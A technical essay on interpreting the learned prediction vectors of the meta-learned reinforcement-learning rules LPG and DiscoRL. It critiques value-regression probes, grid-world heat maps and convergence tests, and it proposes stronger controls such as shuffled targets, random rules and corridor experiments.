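The statistics lie between 0 and 1, so the bound of 0.99 for 51 categories at γ = 0.99 guarantees almost nothing. With 601 categories and the same γ, the bound is 0.08. The bound does not apply to LPG, because its categories have no assigned returns.

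Bootstrapping can also destroy the information that a set of statistics should hold. Rowland and colleagues tried to learn expectiles, which generalise the mean as quantiles generalise the median. Their first method treated the stored expectiles at the next state as sample returns. It described the immediate rewards accurately, but the expectiles collapsed to a single number after repeated bootstrapping. A second method constructed a distribution that fitted the stored expectiles and sampled from it, which kept the errors much lower. A meta-network could in principle learn a similar correction, so a learned rule could still use a set of statistics that isn't closed, at least approximately.

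### Bootstrapping values at several horizons

Bellman closedness as Rowland and colleagues define it concerns a single discount factor. The idea extends easily to a vector of values at several, because each value has its own Bellman equation:

Vγᵢ(s) = E[R + γᵢVγᵢ(s′)]

Each entry needs only itself at the next state, so any selection of discount factors gives a set that can maintain itself exactly.

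With other ways of weighting delays, the value at the next state cannot determine the value now. Hyperbolic discounting, which describes many human and animal choices better than exponential discounting, can weight a reward at delay k by 1/(1 + k). A reward of 1 after one step and a reward of 1.5 after two steps then both have a value of 0.5, but one step earlier their values are 0.333 and 0.375.

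Fedus and colleagues get around this by writing the hyperbolic value as an average of ordinary values over all discount factors:

V_hyp(s) = ∫₀¹ Vγ(s) dγ

Hyperbolic values can be computed from exponentially discounted ones because the integral of γᵏ over γ from 0 to 1 is 1/(1 + k). In practice, the agent learns values for a finite set of discount factors and combines them in a weighted sum. This approximation was tested on a choice between paths, where longer paths led to larger rewards but an unknown risk at every step could end the episode. When the assumed distribution of risks was correct, the mean squared error of the estimated values was 0.002, compared with at least 0.566 for the single discount factors tested. A prediction vector containing values for several discount factors could support hyperbolic values in the same way, even though no single entry would be a hyperbolic value.

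LPG's architecture makes it hard to bootstrap several values separately, because the small network φ reduces the next state's prediction vector to one number before the LSTM receives it. Suppose this number were the value at γ = 0.995, and states A and B had equal values at this discount factor but different values at γ = 0.9. The LSTM would receive the same information about later rewards whether a trajectory ended in A or B, apart from any clue in the action probabilities, so it would have no basis for different targets at γ = 0.9. In theory φ could pack two values into one number, for example by alternating their digits, but a network with 16 hidden units is unlikely to learn this reliably.

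Short-horizon values, however, need less bootstrapping. If every step gave the same reward, the first 20 steps would contribute 88% of the value at γ = 0.9, but only about 10% at γ = 0.995. The LSTM could therefore base targets for short-horizon values largely on the rewards in its 20-step trajectory, at least for states near the beginning. Oh and colleagues tested whether a value regression can recover values at several discount factors from y. Even if it can, this does not show that LPG bootstraps each of them separately.

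All these values also summarize expected reward, so they leave out some differences between futures. For example, a guaranteed reward of 1 and an even chance of 0 or 2 at the same time step have the same expected reward, so they have the same value at every discount factor. To distinguish them, the vector would have to contain something like the variance. The vector could also predict events other than reward.

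### Relabelling the entries

The order of the entries in LPG's prediction vector is arbitrary, so if researchers meta-train LPG twice from different random starting parameters and entry 7 is high near rewards under the first rule, there is no reason to expect entry 7 to be high there under the second.

To see why, take a trained rule and swap entries 7 and 12 everywhere:

1. In the agent, swap the parameters that produce the two entries of y.
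2. In φ, swap the weights that read the two entries.
3. In the LSTM's output layer, swap the weights that produce the two entries of the target ŷ.

φ then returns the same number as before, so the LSTM receives the same inputs and produces the same π̂. The target has its two entries swapped, in line with the swapped prediction. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is a sum over entries, and the order of a sum does not matter, so the agent's update is also the same apart from the swap. The policy is therefore identical after every update, and the agent earns the same rewards.

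The same argument works for any reordering of the entries. With 30 entries, the same rule can be written in 30!, or about 2.7 × 10³², orderings. Meta-training does not favour any of them, because they all produce the same returns and the regularisation terms treat all entries alike. The random starting parameters of the meta-network determine which ordering emerges.

The order of the entries is fixed once meta-training ends. The released Disco103, for example, has fixed weights, so it treats entry 7 the same way in every agent it trains. Comparing an entry across those agents is reasonable, although the entry could still behave differently in different environments or at different stages of training. DiscoRL's two vectors have separate orderings, and the ordering of z has to be the same for every action.

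Comparing two separately learned rules requires some other way to match their predictions. One option is to pair entries that rise and fall together over the same set of states, but this can fail if one rule concentrates a quantity in a single entry and the other spreads it over ten. Training a separate probe for each rule avoids this problem because each probe can find the quantity wherever it is in the vector. However, the probes show only that both vectors contain the information.

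The individual entries may not even be natural units for interpretation. Oh and colleagues also tried a version of LPG whose predictions were 30 unrestricted numbers, with squared distance in place of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Rotating the vectors doesn't change the squared distance between them. For a table-based agent trained by plain gradient descent, a rotation could therefore mix all 30 entries without changing the agent's behaviour, as long as the update rule was adjusted to match. The unrestricted version performed worse, and its meta-training was unstable. In the standard version, general rotations change the divergence, so by this argument only reorderings of the entries are guaranteed to leave behaviour unchanged.

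### Why a learned rule has no convergence guarantee

Temporal-difference learning converges because each update makes different starting estimates more alike. If two tables of estimates for the same environment and policy differ by at most D at any state, then their targets R + γV(s′) for the same reward and next state differ by at most γD. With γ = 0.9, replacing every estimate with its average target ten times reduces the largest difference to at most 35% of its original size. With more rounds, both tables converge to the true values. Learning from random samples adds noise, so the usual guarantee also requires a shrinking step size.

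The design of a learned rule doesn't guarantee that its targets bring different predictions closer together. For example, an agent might stay in one state and have a prediction x between 0 and 1, which it replaces with its target at each update.

- If the target is 1 − x, a prediction that starts at 0.2 alternates between 0.2 and 0.8 for ever.
- If the target is 3x² − 2x³, predictions below 0.5 fall towards 0 and predictions above 0.5 rise towards 1. The prediction settles, but where it ends up depends on where it started.

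The entries of LPG's y are probabilities, so they cannot grow without limit, but they could behave in either of these ways. In the second case, an observer might mistake a difference caused only by two agents' random starting parameters for information about their environments.

Meta-training discourages such behaviour when it reduces the return, but does not rule it out. A rule could also behave well in its training environments and badly elsewhere. In DiscoRL, the memory that persists across updates complicates this further.

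Even if LPG's predictions converged, we could not infer their meaning from convergence alone. The collapsed expectiles, for example, converged to poor estimates of the true expectiles. Oh and colleagues investigated whether LPG's predictions converge in practice by starting the same agent's predictions from different random values.

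## Maps of predictions beside true values in grid worlds

A direct way to inspect a prediction vector y is to plot it. In a grid world, each entry of y gives one number per square, so we can plot that entry as a heat map beside a heat map of the true values. Oh and colleagues began their analysis of LPG this way.

### Making the maps

The procedure has four steps.

1. Build a tabular grid world that the rule has not seen. Theirs had two goals worth 1 and two worth −1, and the agent's set of possible actions was also new to the rule.
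2. Choose a near-optimal policy and hold it fixed.
3. Let the trained rule update y over and over, ignoring its output for the policy.
4. Compute the policy's true values and draw them beside 30 maps, one for each entry of y.

The policy has to stay fixed because the true values would change if the agent kept improving. Under these conditions, temporal-difference learning would converge to the true values, so the maps show what LPG learns when it replaces temporal-difference learning.

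A state in LPG's tabular worlds consists of the agent's position and the set of objects still present. An 11 × 11 grid with four objects therefore has 121 × 2⁴ = 1,936 states. A single heat map can show only one combination of objects, such as when all four remain.

### Computing the true values exactly

With the policy fixed, the environment reduces to a matrix and a list. The matrix P contains the probability P(s, s′) of moving from state s to state s′ in one step, and the list r contains the average next reward in each state. Avrachenkov, Gregoris and Litvak (2026), in *Linking PageRank, Time Reversal, and Policy Evaluation*, write the Bellman equations for all states at once and solve them:

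v = r + γPv

(I − γP)v = r

v = (I − γP)⁻¹r = r + γPr + γ²P²r + …

Here v is the list of true values and I is the identity matrix. The solution is unique when γ is below 1. The term Pᵏr contains each state's expected reward k steps later, so the series is the discounted sum of expected rewards over time.

Collecting an object in these worlds may end the episode, so the value calculation must handle endings. One method adds a terminal state that leads only to itself and gives no reward. *Unifying task specification in reinforcement learning* (2016) instead sets the discount to zero on the transition that ends the episode. The paper uses a small chain to show that making the discount depend on the state instead of the transition can give wrong values. The same problem would arise in a grid world, where collecting an object may end the episode but crossing the same square later does not. If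 a step ends the episode with probability ε, the value of the next state is multiplied by γ(1 − ε) instead of γ.

In the three-state chain from A to B to C, with γ = 0.9, the inverse matrix is small enough to print.

| Starting state | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each number is the expected discounted count of visits to the column's state. A state's value is the sum of the numbers in its row, each multiplied by the reward for leaving that column's state. Only leaving C gives a reward, which is 1, so the values are the numbers in the last column (0.81, 0.9 and 1).

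For larger problems, *A Tutorial Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends starting from any estimate v and repeatedly replacing it with r + γPv, instead of computing the inverse. Reducing the largest error to 1% of its original size takes up to 44 rounds at γ = 0.9 and 919 at γ = 0.995.

These values are exact for the matrix, but the matrix leaves out the limit on episode length because the state does not include the step number. This matters little if the agent reaches its goals quickly. Atari games have far too many states for this method, so the DiscoRL analysis plots predictions over time instead.

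### What the maps looked like

Oh and colleagues report that some entries of y were large around the positive goals and spread to nearby states, much as the true values did. They conclude that LPG makes agents predict future rewards and use those predictions for bootstrapping.

This claim is about some of the 30 entries in one illustrated world, and it rests on a comparison by eye. With 30 maps to look through, there is a fair chance that one will resemble the value map, particularly if they all vary smoothly from square to square. The entries also add up to 1, so when some rise near a goal, others must fall, and a dip there is not separate evidence.

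The maps are weaker evidence for bootstrapping than for reward prediction. LPG's LSTM reads 20 steps of experience backwards, so a reward at the end of a trajectory can affect the target for its first state within a single update. On an open 11 × 11 grid, an agent that can move diagonally needs at most 10 steps to reach any square. A rule could therefore produce most of the map using only the rewards inside its trajectories. Predictions that spread from the goal along a corridor much longer than 20 squares would be better evidence of bootstrapping, because information about the goal could reach distant squares' predictions only through the predictions for later states.

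### Starting from two random vectors

LPG has no convergence guarantee, so the pattern in a map might depend on y's random initial values. To test this, Oh and colleagues gave the same agent two different random sets of predictions, y₀ and y₁, and updated both with the same rule. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two and averaged it over 128 grid worlds. Within about 200 updates, y₀ and y₁ were almost equal.

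A low average could still include a few failures, but not many, because the divergence is never negative. If the average were 0.01, for example, at most 12 of the 128 worlds could have a divergence of 0.1 or more.

Predictions that cycled, or whose final values depended on their starting values, would usually have stayed apart in this test. LPG's predictions came together, so for a fixed policy they appear to depend on the environment and the policy rather than on their starting values. In this sense they have a stable meaning under the trained rule. Under another rule, predictions might converge just as reliably to a different vector, if only because the order of the entries is arbitrary.

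Convergence does not show what the predictions mean. Predictions of value would pass the test, and so would predictions of the number of steps remaining. A rule that always set every entry to 1/30 would pass perfectly, although its predictions would contain no information. The maps rule out this constant rule because the entries differ from square to square.

The test also held the policy fixed. In ordinary training the policy changes with every update, so y may lag behind the vector it would eventually reach. The result applies only to LPG and may not carry over to DiscoRL, which has persistent memory.

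### Reward or termination?

Any quantity that an agent learns by bootstrapping spreads outwards from its source, as the visit counts in the chain do. The column for C is identical to the list of values, even though its calculation used no rewards. Researchers call such a table of expected visits the successor representation. *Accelerating Learning in Constructive Predictive Frameworks with the Successor Representation* (2018) maps one row of it for a grid world, with darker squares where the agent expects to spend more time.

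LPG is unlikely to learn every quantity of this kind. A conference reviewer of the paper by Oh and colleagues objected that the rule's few inputs may force y to be roughly a value function. The inputs do limit what y can represent. The rule receives no observations, and the starting values of y seem to have no lasting effect, so any differences between squares in the final maps must come from the rewards, termination flags or action probabilities, combined with how the squares connect.

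The termination flag is the most obvious alternative to reward. A rule could set the target to 1 on a step that ends the episode, and otherwise to γ times the prediction at the next state. The prediction would then be a discounted measure of closeness to termination. In *Terminal Prediction as an Auxiliary Task for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and Taylor (2019) trained agents to make a similar prediction of how far through an episode they were, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. These agents did better than the standard version in most of the tested games and about as well in the rest. However, the benefit came through layers shared with the policy, and LPG's table-based agents have no such layers.

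In several of LPG's tabular training worlds, collecting an object can also end the episode.

| World | Objects worth 1 | Objects worth −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | Two, which never end the episode | Two; one ends it with probability 0.5, the other never does |
| Sparse | One, which always ends it | One, which always ends it |
| Long horizon | Two, which never end it | Two, each with probability 0.5 |
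| Longer horizon | Two, each with probability 0.1 | Five, each with probability 0.8 |
| Long dense | Four, which never end it | None |

The two readings are hardest to separate in a world like the sparse one. If the policy always reaches the positive object, value and closeness to termination are equal on every square, because the agent receives a reward of 1 exactly when the episode ends. The negative object also ends the episode, but it doesn't help separate the readings, because a good policy avoids it and neither quantity peaks beside it.

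The published map shows the reward of each of its four goals, but not the probability that each goal ends the episode. If the positive goals never end the episode, closeness to termination cannot explain the peaks around them. If they always end it, we cannot tell from the map whether closeness to termination explains the peaks.

The delayed chains give some reason to doubt that y as a whole tracks only termination. Both branches of a chain end after the same number of steps, so closeness to termination doesn't distinguish them. But when a chain is longer than one trajectory, the agent can learn from the rule which first choice was right only if the predictions differ between the branches. Individual entries could still track termination, and the map is evidence about those entries.

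### A proposed check

A stronger test would move the reward while leaving termination in place. The check described here is a proposal, not a published experiment.

In this example, an agent always steps right along a corridor of five squares, with γ = 0.9. It collects object B on the step from square 3 to square 4, and object A on the step out of square 5. Both objects are present in every version of the world, and only their properties change. In the third version, the agent stays where it is after collecting A and receives nothing more.

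| Version | Value on squares 1 to 5 | Closeness to termination on squares 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A is worth 1 and ends the episode; B is worth 0 | 0.656, 0.729, 0.81, 0.9, 1 | 0.656, 0.729, 0.81, 0.9, 1 |
| A is worth 0 and ends the episode; B is worth 1 | 0.81, 0.9, 1, 0, 0 | 0.656, 0.729, 0.81, 0.9, 1 |
| A is worth 1 and does not end the episode; B is worth 0 | 0.656, 0.729, 0.81, 0.9, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

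In each version, the experimenter would let the rule update y until y settled, then redraw the maps. An entry that represents reward should change between the first and second versions but not between the first and third. An entry that represents termination should change only between the first and third, and one that mixes the two should change in both comparisons. Each entry can be compared across versions because the rule stays the same. Repeating each run from several random starting vectors would show how large a difference must be to exceed the variation caused by the starting vector.

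A simpler version keeps the original grid world but has the agent move randomly instead of following a near-optimal policy, so it reaches negative goals as well as positive ones. If every goal ends the episode, closeness to termination is high around both kinds of goal, while value is high only around the positive ones.

Hiding the termination flag from the rule would be less informative, because without the flag an agent bootstraps from the end of one episode into the start of the next, which changes the values it learns along with any prediction of termination. When Luo hid the flag from A2C in the game Catch, while the game still restarted as usual, the agent's score fell from 0.996 to 0.0007. It recovered to 0.992 when an artificial signal arrived every 29 steps. Luo's experiments measured how well agents learned but did not examine what their predictions represented.

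Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated reward from the place where it usually appears. They trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which the only reward was a coin at the far right of each level, and reaching it ended the episode. They then compared the agent's value estimates at different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. Even an output trained as a value function had come to depend on the reward's usual location.

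The corridor check would test how the update rule's targets affect the maps. The agent would learn y afresh in each version, and any change in the maps would come from those targets. Langosco and colleagues instead showed a trained network new images without retraining it, so their result concerns the features the network had learned to rely on.

The check needs little computing power. *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* came with the first complete open-source implementation of LPG, which takes about three hours to meta-train on a single V100 graphics processor. The paper's grid worlds set each object's reward separately from its probability of ending the episode. In the original training worlds, by contrast, every object was worth 1 or −1, so a rule trained only there might respond oddly to an object that ends the episode and is worth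 nothing. But the new rule would not be the one Oh and colleagues mapped, so the result would not settle how to read their figure.

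## Recovering values at several discount factors from the predictions

The maps let a reader compare y with the true values by eye, one entry at a time. Oh and colleagues also ran a value regression, training a small separate model to compute true values from all 30 entries together. The model recovered values at several discount factors from the same vector, so y contains more information than an ordinary value function does. The experiment doesn't show how much of this information comes from bootstrapping, or whether the update rule uses it.

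### The value regression

The procedure has four steps.

1. In many grid worlds, hold a policy fixed and let the trained rule update y, as for the maps. The discount factor that the rule receives is 0.995.
2. Compute the policy's true values at several discount factors from 0.995 down to 0.9.
3. For each discount factor, train a small neural network g to predict a state's true value from its y. The network has 30 inputs and one output.
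4. Test g on 10 grid worlds that played no part in its training. Measure the mean squared error repeatedly while the rule is still updating y, to show how the error changes as policy evaluation proceeds.

The comparison used TD(λ), a standard form of temporal-difference learning that averages targets that bootstrap after one step, two steps and so on. TD(λ) learned the value at a discount factor of 0.995, and a second network, h, predicted the values at the other discount factors from that value alone.

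At a discount factor of 0.995, the predictions from y were almost as accurate as those from the TD(λ) value. At lower discount factors, y still captured the true values, while the TD(λ) value contained too little information to do so. The rule had never received such low discount factors, since its γ input was always 0.995 or 0.99 during meta-training.

The result partly answers the conference reviewer who suspected that y was roughly a value function and asked Oh and colleagues to show that LPG's prediction differs enough from the Bellman equation. Values at several discount factors amount to more than a single value function, but they all still summarize expected reward. The regression also tests only the quantities that the experimenter picks, so it could not detect the visit frequencies that y might encode, according to *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*.

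### Why memorisation is an unlikely explanation

A probe can score well because of what it has memorised rather than what its input contains. To measure how large this effect can be, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to name each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same one wherever the word appeared, and trained new probes on these labels. A probe could learn the random labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They call this second task a control task, and the difference between the scores on the real and random labels the probe's selectivity.

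| Probe | Accuracy on real labels | Accuracy on random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe was no better than the linear one at the real task, but it memorised far more. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units removed much of this capacity to memorise and left accuracy almost unchanged. Dropout, a popular way to regularise such networks, did not reliably help.

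Memorising labels helped in that experiment because most of the words in the test data had also appeared in the training data. In the value regression, the test worlds are new, and the network g receives only 30 numbers, with no coordinates and nothing to identify the world. A memorised map of the training worlds would therefore give wrong answers. If an experimenter assigned a random value to every state of every world, no probe could predict the values in a new world better than by guessing the average. Testing on held-out worlds thus serves much of the purpose of a control task, and g's capacity is less of a concern than it would be for a probe of a language model.

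However, the test set is effectively small. A grid world with four objects can have 1,936 states, but their errors are not independent because the states share one layout and one policy. With ten such sets of states, the sample size for estimating uncertainty is closer to 10 than to 19,360.

Testing on held-out worlds also cannot rule out a shortcut that works in every world. Under a near-optimal policy, the value at discount factor 0.9 depends mostly on how soon the next positive reward arrives. If a state leads to rewards of 1 after 5 steps and after 15 steps, its value at 0.9 is 0.59 + 0.21 = 0.80, almost three quarters of which comes from the nearer reward. So g could predict values at 0.9 fairly well from a vector that encoded only the number of steps to the next reward.

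A more specific control could test for this. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) faced a similar problem with probes that predicted success or failure from a language model's hidden states. A state's position alone helped predict success, so a probe might have learned only position. The control shuffled the labels only among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate the same. All 50 real probes scored higher than their controls. In grid worlds, the equivalent is to shuffle true values among states that are the same number of steps from their next reward. If g does no better on the real values than on the shuffled ones, it has probably recovered only the distance.

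*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises random control tasks for being too unlike the real task, since the best model for a random task only memorises. Shuffling larger units preserves more structure. For instance, *Refit the Probe* (2026) moved whole sequences of labels from one input sequence to another. An experimenter could likewise exchange whole value maps between grid worlds of the same size. The exchanged maps would still vary smoothly and tend to be high near the centre, which is relatively close to every other cell. Any success g had on them would show how much it relies on such general features of grids.

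### Thirty numbers against one

The comparison between g and h is unequal because g has 30 inputs and h has one. This is partly intended, since an ordinary value function provides only one number per state. In the earlier example, two states have equal values at a discount factor of 0.995 but different values at 0.9, so no function of the value at 0.995 could give the correct value at 0.9 for both. But h can also fail for reasons other than missing information.

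Suppose each world contained one reward of 1 and nothing else. A state k steps from the reward would have the values 0.995ᵏ and 0.9ᵏ, so one would determine the other:

V₀.₉ = (V₀.₉₉₅)^(ln 0.9 / ln 0.995) ≈ (V₀.₉₉₅)²¹

The single value is then enough to compute the other, but h has to raise it to the 21st power, which greatly magnifies errors. Ten steps from the reward, the two values are 0.951 and 0.349. If TD(λ) overestimates the first by 1%, the formula overestimates the second by 23%. Part of h's error at low discount factors may therefore come from small errors in TD(λ)'s estimates. Giving h the exact value at 0.995 would remove this source.

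What h can fit also depends on whether it has a hidden layer. Oh and colleagues describe g as a "1-layer" multi-layer perceptron but don't give its width. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* uses the same phrase for a network with one hidden layer of 200 units, which can fit a curve. If the phrase instead meant a network with no hidden layer, and h had the same form, h could fit only a straight line. In the single-reward example, a line would explain about 98% of the variance in V₀.₉ for delays of up to 10 steps, but only about three quarters for delays of up to 50.

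The errors at different discount factors are also on different scales. If the delays from 0 to 10 steps are equally common in the single-reward example, a probe that always guesses the average has a mean squared error of 0.00024 at 0.995 and 0.042 at 0.9. The first error is very small even though the probe uses no information about the state. In worlds where rewards keep reappearing, values at 0.995 can be much larger than 1, and the error at 0.995 may be the larger one. This doesn't affect the comparison between g and h at one discount factor, but comparing an error at 0.9 with an error at 0.995 is not very informative unless each is divided by the error of a suitable baseline.

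Two recent studies use shuffled targets as a baseline. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) expresses each probe's error as a percentage of the error of a control probe trained on shuffled targets. *Probing Geospatial SSL Representations with Environmental Signals* (2026) compares the share of variance a probe explains (R²) on true and permuted targets. Either measure would put LPG's results at different discount factors on the same scale.

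Values at nearby discount factors, such as 0.95 and 0.9, are closely related, so recovering values at several discount factors does not amount to several independent findings. Two numbers are enough to recover a timeline with a single reward, and a regression may succeed at five discount factors even if y contains only two or three independent quantities.

### Comparison with an untrained rule

Oh and colleagues report no value regression from any other vector of 30 numbers, so the experiment does not show how much of the information in y is due to meta-training. A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025) made a similar comparison in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, which probed SynFlowNet, a network that designs molecules one step at a time. Linear probes predicted the molecules' chemical properties well from its activations, and probes trained on random labels scored no better than chance.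 But the R² for drug-likeness was 0.586 with the trained network and 0.581 with a network that had the same architecture and random weights. Training added no more than 0.036 to the R² for any of the 11 properties, so most of the information the probes used was already present in the description of the molecule.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result for the language model BERT. Probes classified film reviews as positive or negative better than chance at every layer, but no layer's score differed significantly from those of 100 copies of the model with random weights.

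One random copy is not enough for a comparison. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which tested networks that process recordings of brain activity, the scores of two random versions of the same network differed by 0.030 on average and by as much as 0.115. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends testing the trained network against B random ones:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

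With 20 random networks the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

For LPG, this control would work better if it randomised the update rule instead of just leaving y untrained. The experimenter would give the meta-network random weights, let it update y in the same grid worlds, and then run the same regression. In a table-based agent, an untrained y is a list of random starting numbers unrelated to the world. No probe could predict values from it in a new world, so outperforming that baseline would prove little.

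A probe might be able to recover short-horizon values even when the rule is random. The rule's LSTM processes the rewards backwards and keeps traces of them that fade at different rates in different units. The 30 targets mix these traces, and a discounted value is also a sum of rewards with fading weights. Recovery would probably be much worse at a discount factor of 0.995, because traces in an untrained LSTM usually fade within several steps. This is a conjecture from the architecture, but testing it would take little compute because random rules need no meta-training.

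### How much of each value the 20-step window contains

Short-horizon values, as noted earlier, could come largely from the 20 steps of reward in each trajectory. For the first state of a trajectory, the value splits into a part that the rule can observe and a part that it has to estimate:

Vγ(s) = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ¹⁹r₁₉ + γ²⁰ E[Vγ(Sₜ₊₂₀)]

Here r₀ to r₁₉ are the expected rewards on the next 20 steps. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, γ²⁰ is 0.12, so an error of 1 in the estimate of the later value changes the total by only 0.12. With γ at 0.995, γ²⁰ is 0.90, so the same error changes the total by 0.90.

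States later in the trajectory have fewer observed rewards after them, and the last has only one. The table shows how much of the value comes from observed rewards if every step gives the same reward.

| Discount factor | γ²⁰ | Share observed from the first state | Average share over all 20 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 0.90 | 10% | 5% |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 18% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 0.36 | 64% | 39% |
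| 0.9 | 0.12 | 88% | 60% |

Because rewards in the grid worlds do not arrive at every step, the window can contain more of the value than the table suggests. In the sparse training world, an agent that can move diagonally reaches the positive object within 12 steps, which ends the episode, so for the first state of a full trajectory the window contains the whole value at any discount factor. In worlds where objects reappear over hundreds of steps, the table's figures for a discount factor of 0.995 are more realistic.

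This argument is an inference from LPG's published design, and Oh and colleagues did not test it. It implies that recovering the value at a discount factor of 0.995 is stronger evidence for bootstrapping than recovering values at 0.9. In worlds with continuing rewards, the value at 0.995 requires information from beyond the window, which has to come from predictions at later states. Recovering values at 0.9 is more surprising, because the rule never received that discount factor, but those values may come mostly from rewards inside the trajectories.

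### What the scalar bottleneck implies

The LSTM receives y only as the single number φ(y). At a typical point, moving y slightly in 28 of its 29 independent directions barely changes φ(y), but the network g can use information in all 29.

In a table-based agent, y affects the policy only through φ(y). Information about values at a discount factor of 0.9 may therefore be easy to decode from y but have no effect on how the agent learns. φ(y) may also combine several values into a number that works better than any one of them. The value regression cannot distinguish these cases because it does not use φ(y).

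The bottleneck also makes it hard for the rule to bootstrap several values separately. If the agent keeps accurate values at several discount factors, most of the detail probably comes from targets computed near the beginning of trajectories, where the LSTM can use many rewards.

Unused information could appear in y because nothing removes it. For example, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so the models could not have used tense to do the task. In one of the models, a probe still identified the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for the same model trained on mixed tenses. Most of the information about tense had come from the pretrained word vectors, since accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4% when similar models started from random vectors instead.

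In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether a language model uses the same features as a probe trained on its activations. The probe predicts whether a statement is true. They removed features from the activations and counted how often the model's own true-or-false answer changed. Removing features that strongly affected both the probe and the answer changed up to 27% of answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered mainly to the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The features that the probe relied on most were therefore a poor guide to those that the model used.

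Oh and colleagues have some evidence that LPG benefits from learning what to predict. They trained LPG-V, which learns only how to update the policy and uses a value function trained by TD(λ). LPG-V did much worse than LPG on the training environments and was not clearly better than A2C. This does not show that LPG uses values at several discount factors, because LPG-V also lacks anything else a learned prediction might provide, such as a single number better suited to bootstrapping.

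Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that even a successful ablation shows that the information matters, but not what role it plays. For example, if removing the information about values at a discount factor of 0.9 slowed an LPG agent's learning, the rule might have been using that information as a value or as a sign that a reward is near.

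### An improved protocol

The protocol proposed here keeps the original regression and adds the missing comparisons. It requires the trained rule's weights, which anyone who meta-trains LPG will have.

1. **Vary the worlds.** Use at least 100 held-out layouts, and vary the rewards and the probabilities of termination separately. Then a probe that relies only on distance or termination will make visible errors.
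2. **Train two probes for each discount factor.** One should be linear and the other should have a hidden layer of about 10 units. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that when a linear probe fails, the information may still be present in a form that only a nonlinear probe can recover.
3. **Report R² within each world as well as overall.** A probe can achieve a high overall score by recognising which worlds are rich in rewards, even if it cannot rank the states inside a world. Estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole worlds.
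4. **Repeat the regression with other inputs**, using the same probes and the same worlds.

| Input to the probe | Numbers per state | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| y from the trained rule | 30 | The original result |
| Exact value at 0.995 | 1 | How far one value determines the others, without estimation error |
| Average reward and termination flag on each of the next 20 steps | 40 | How much the window provides without bootstrapping |
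| y from each of 20 or more random rules | 30 | How much the architecture provides without meta-training |
| TD(λ) values at 0.995 and 0.9 | 2 | What a simple hand-designed vector achieves |
| φ(y) from the trained rule | 1 | What the LSTM can receive through y |

The last row is the most direct test of the bottleneck. If φ(y) predicts the value at 0.9 no better than the exact value at 0.995 does, there is little evidence that the additional short-horizon information reaches the LSTM through y.

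5. **Test states whose rewards lie beyond the window.** Build two corridors in which the agent always steps right. From the starting square of one, a reward of 1 arrives after 30 steps. From the starting square of the other, a reward of 1.162 arrives after 60 steps.

| Starting square | Value at 0.995 | Value at 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of 1 after 30 steps | 0.860 | 0.401 |
| Reward of 1.162 after 60 steps | 0.860 | 0.187 |

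No 20-step trajectory from either starting square reaches a reward. If φ(y) carried only the value at 0.995, the LSTM would receive identical inputs from both corridors, and y would settle at the same vector on both squares. A clear difference between the two vectors would show that the rule passes more than that value back through bootstrapping. If φ(y) followed the value at another discount factor, the experimenter could choose rewards that give both corridors the same value at that factor.

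6. **Change the information and let the agent keep learning.** *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) provides a precedent for following probes with interventions. It trained linear probes, including one for value, on an agent that plays a box-pushing puzzle. To test whether the agent used the concepts that the probes had found, the researchers edited its activations and counted how often its actions changed accordingly. In LPG, the equivalent edit would change the decoded value at 0.9 while keeping the one at 0.995 fixed, and the outcome to measure would be the agent's later updates.

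## What DiscoRL's predictions anticipate in Atari games

Atari games have too many states for anyone to compute true values exactly. In the *Nature* article on DiscoRL, Oh and colleagues instead compared the prediction vectors with the agent's rewards, its choice of actions and the picture on the screen, all of which can be recorded during play. They studied agents trained with Disco57, using plots over time, maps of the pixels that affect each output, and probes. They conclude that the vectors contain information about what will happen a moderate time ahead, such as large rewards and how decisively the agent will act.

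### Confidence over time

A heat map of every entry is impractical when a vector has hundreds of them. The time plots reduce the vector to one number per step, its confidence, which is the negative of its entropy:

confidence(y) = Σᵢ yᵢ log yᵢ

With 600 categories, as in the released version, it behaves as follows.

| Prediction vector | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Equal probability on all 600 categories | −6.40 |
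| Equal probability on 10 categories | −2.30 |
| All probability on category 7 | 0 |
| All probability on category 12 | 0 |

In Ms Pacman, confidence often spiked before large rewards. This fits the game, where most rewards are dots worth 10 points, while a ghost is worth at least 200 and usually takes a short chase to catch. In Breakout, confidence often spiked before the policy put most of its probability on one action. This also fits the game, because the agent's choice hardly matters while the ball is moving away from the paddle but matters a great deal just before the ball returns.

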